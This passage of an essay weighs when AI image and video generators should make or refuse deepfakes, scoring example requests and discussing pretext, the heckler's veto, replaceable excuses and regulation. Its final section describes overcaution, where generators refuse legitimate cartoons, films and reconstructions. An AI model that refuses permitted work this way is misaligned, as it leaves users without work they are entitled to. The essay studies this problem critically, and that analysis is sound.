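| Deception | 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 | 0.002 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Expression and coordination | 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 6 | 0.2 × 50 × 0.8 = 8 | 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Pretext | 0.001 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 4 | 0 | 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
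| Influence on viewers who know | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2 | 0.3 × 20 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Injury to the person shown | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 20 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.6 × 100 × 0.8 = 48 | 0 |
| Expected harm | about 0.1 | 22 | about 65 | about 1 |
| Deception test | Make it | Make it | Make it | Refuse |
| Fuller test | Make it | Refuse | Refuse | Make it |

The two tests give the same answer only for the cartoon. It may annoy the prime minister, but the system should draw it if the joke is worth even one point to the people who enjoy it.

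The crime video passes the deception test because its label tells viewers that the footage is artificial. But the video could still help angry residents find each other or give them something to cite, and some viewers will miss the label or see a copy without it. If the video is worth two points to the user, the expected harm is 11 times the benefit.

Someone who thinks that harm requires belief will object to the figures for coordination and pretext. The research on social cover supports part of this objection, because an excuse works only if onlookers think the speaker might have been convinced, and a prominent label makes that less likely. If we divide both figures by ten, the total falls to 13. If we also assume that the label works perfectly and remove deception, it falls to 8. The system should still refuse, but the reasons are now that the video insults a minority and may affect how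 viewers see them. Both harms are less certain than a riot, and a society that values free speech highly may not want to prevent them. So the answer depends on belief more than it seemed to from the first total.

The circumstances of a request matter as much as its content. A museum might want the same video for an exhibition on racist propaganda, with no recent attack in the news and no plan to post it online. The risk of a riot would then be close to zero, and the educational benefit could be considerable.

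The sexual image gets the highest total because the classmate is likely to find out about it, and the word "FAKE" will not comfort her much. A better reason to refuse is one Kirkpatrick would give, that making the image wrongs her even if nobody else ever sees it. The formula misses this because it counts only harms, and almost every probability in it would fall to zero if the student could guarantee that nobody else would see the image. A system should therefore treat her lack of consent as decisive, without weighing it against the student's enjoyment. If the person shown might be under 18, the system should refuse regardless of consent.

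The film footage fails the deception test because it has to look real. Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI-generated backgrounds in a film are unlikely to count as deep fakes, but fully AI-generated actors probably do. If AI generated the election workers, the film-maker would therefore have to disclose it, though a discreet notice would be enough in an evidently fictional film. The guidelines do not require her to consider what strangers might do with the clip if it spreads beyond the audience she can foresee, but the fuller test includes that risk. If she wanted the name and logo of a real county a week before a real election, the chance of deception might be ten times higher and the added contribution 0.5 instead of 0.3. Deception alone would then contribute 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 10 points. If the film is worth five points, the system should offer an invented county instead,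 which would make very little difference to her.

### What the system cannot see

A generator has only the request and perhaps a few earlier messages to go on, which don't show who will post the result, what caption they will add, or whether a user who claims to be making a film really is. This is a serious problem for any test based on consequences. It is also a problem for the deception test, because someone can crop out a label or present a harmless picture as something it isn't. A user who wants to blame a minority for a crime could ask for "men breaking into a shop" and name the minority in the caption.

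The system can still choose a good policy for everyone who is likely to send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for footage of burning ballots in an invented county, and 20 of them plan to pass it off as real. Each of those 20 has a one in ten chance of causing 1,000 points of harm, and refusal would prevent 30 per cent of that harm, so refusing one of them prevents 30 points on average. Refusing all 1,000 people would prevent 600 points of harm, but the other 980 people would lose five points each, or 4,900 in total. Counting only harm from deception, a general refusal would be justified if more than one in seven users were dishonest.

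Asking for evidence may not help either. Suppose 60 per cent of honest film-makers can produce a page of script, but only 10 per cent of dishonest users can. Requiring a script would turn away 18 dishonest users and prevent 540 points of harm, but it would also turn away 392 honest users and lose 1,960 points of benefit. Once people knew about the rule, dishonest users would get a chatbot to write a script.

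The same reasoning supports refusal where few users have a good purpose. Hardly anyone needs a sexual image of a classmate, so refusing every such request does little harm to legitimate users. The EU's new ban also judges a developer by what its system will foreseeably produce and what the developer does to prevent it, not by whether the developer knew what a particular user intended. A company can also learn from mistakes. Google says people can report a picture that a user has made of them without their explicit consent, though they must use a different process to have it removed. In 2026 Google withdrew an image generator from Google Earth after misleading reconstructions made with it had spread.

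### Satire, protest and threats

Almost anything can serve as a pretext, including a novel or an accurate report of a crime. If a system refused to make anything that somebody might use this way, it would refuse to make most pictures of politicians, police officers and immigrants, including those that expose real injustice.

Possible use as a pretext should therefore count for little by itself. In the formula, it matters only to the extent that violence or persecution is likely and severe, and that a refusal would make it less likely. For most political images, at least one of these factors is close to zero. A system could reasonably require a specific target, people who already want to hurt that target, and a current trigger before giving much weight to pretext. The cartoon of the prime minister has a specific target and probably people who want to hurt that target, but no trigger. This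 rule would miss some dangerous requests, since hostility can build over months without an obvious trigger, but it would protect a lot of legitimate speech.

A harder problem is that counting all expected harm rewards people for making threats. Suppose a group announces that it will attack anyone who draws its leader. The probability of violence goes up, so a system that follows the formula will refuse to draw him, and the group gains control over what others can say. Lawyers call this a *heckler's veto*. One solution is to exclude violence by people the item offends and count only violence it might encourage against the people it attacks. The system would then count the harm if the crime video could encourage residents to attack the minority it shows, but not the risk that the leader's supporters would attack a cartoonist. This means accepting some real risk to bystanders who haven't chosen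 it, as well as to the cartoonist, who presumably has.

Protest is the most difficult case. Suppose police really did beat a demonstrator, nobody filmed it, and her friends want a realistic reconstruction. The video could start a riot, even though the beating happened. Refusing to make it would help the police avoid criticism. But a photorealistic video would invent details that her friends can't vouch for, and would help the police dismiss everything as fake. A drawing or animation based on her account seems better than either. But drawings may attract less attention, and the philosopher Brown argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most of the value of free speech comes from reaching an audience. Brown is writing about platforms that hide posts, and adds that the right to free speech usually protects people from interference without entitling them to help. By that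 standard, a generator that declines to make a video has not silenced anyone. This argument would be less convincing if a few companies made all the good generators and refused the same political subjects.

The test will also seem biased to some users. A system might refuse to make a video of someone from a threatened minority committing a crime but make the same video about a group nobody is threatening. The difference in risk could be real, but these users will see only that the system protects one group and not the other. Developers can't remove this problem without ignoring who is in danger, but they can reduce it by asking the same questions about every party and group and by publishing examples of what their systems will and won't make.

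### Replaceable excuses

A man who wants an excuse to attack immigrants can find one elsewhere if a generator refuses him. He can put a false caption on old footage, repeat a rumour, or download a model and run it on his own computer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* lists several capable image models that run locally, outside any company's moderation. If substitutes are easy to find, refusing may inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

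The formula allows for this, because *a* is small when a substitute would work just as well. In the crime video example, *a* is only 0.2 for pretext. But it is rarely zero, because old footage may show the wrong street or people, and a person acting in anger may give up when the first generator refuses.

It is also better to calculate a for a rule that all companies could adopt than for one company's refusal. Suppose five companies run equally good generators and all are willing to make a video. If only one refused, the user would go to one of the other four, so a is zero for each company, and all five make it. But if all five refused, and 70 per cent of users gave up instead of installing a model themselves, 70 per cent of the videos would never be made. A company that refuses alone achieves less, though its example may make a common rule or a law more likely.

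"Somebody else would have made it" is a poor excuse for making a sexual image. The student's classmate has a complaint against whoever actually makes the picture of her.

### Rules that do not depend on technology

If the harm comes from what an item claims and who wants to use it, it should not matter whether AI made the item. A rule limited to AI misses fakes made without it and may encourage people to use them. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader. According to the European Commission, one of the Act's measures for reducing risks on very large platforms is to mark false items that look authentic, whatever tools people used to make them.

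The same principle applies to editing. If someone asks an AI video editor to cut eight seconds from a minister's speech, the system should notice if the cut reverses his meaning. It also shouldn't treat a harmless request as suspicious just because the result is synthetic.

Some rules that apply only to AI are still defensible. A government can inspect a handful of large developers much more easily than millions of people with editing software, and a generator can make thousands of variations of a fake in the time it takes a person to edit one. Rules against all misleading media would also give officials more power over ordinary speech. A reasonable compromise is to define the harm without mentioning technology, and to add duties for AI companies where their systems make that harm easier to cause or more common.

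### The cost of wrong refusals

People notice a harmful fake but not a video that a system refused to make, so developers have a stronger incentive to avoid embarrassing outputs than to avoid unnecessary refusals. Those refusals mostly harm people without alternatives. A student film-maker who lacks a large studio's budget for actors may have to drop a scene of ballots being burned. A citizen who cannot draw, or pay a cartoonist as a newspaper can, may have no other way to make her joke.

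Refusals can also prevent people from showing real suffering. The European Commission says that a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media does not qualify for the lighter labelling that applies to art. That seems sensible, because viewers could mistake the video for historical footage, and deniers could then use it to cast doubt on genuine film. But the Commission requires a label and does not ban the video. A generator that refused every request about the Holocaust would stop teachers and survivors' families from making openly artificial reconstructions, without hindering deniers.

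Developers should count refusals of legitimate requests in the same audits that count harmful outputs, and report both rates for each kind of request. A combined rate would hide the difference between refusing a tenth of political cartoons and making a tenth of the sexual deepfakes that users ask for. In many doubtful cases, the system can avoid choosing between refusing and complying by changing the picture. For example, it can draw the prime minister as a cartoon, invent a county or remove the name of the minority. If the user explains why the changes would ruin the work, the system should reconsider. If the user insists on a real target, a realistic style and a release on the day of a riot, the system has a stronger reason to refuse.
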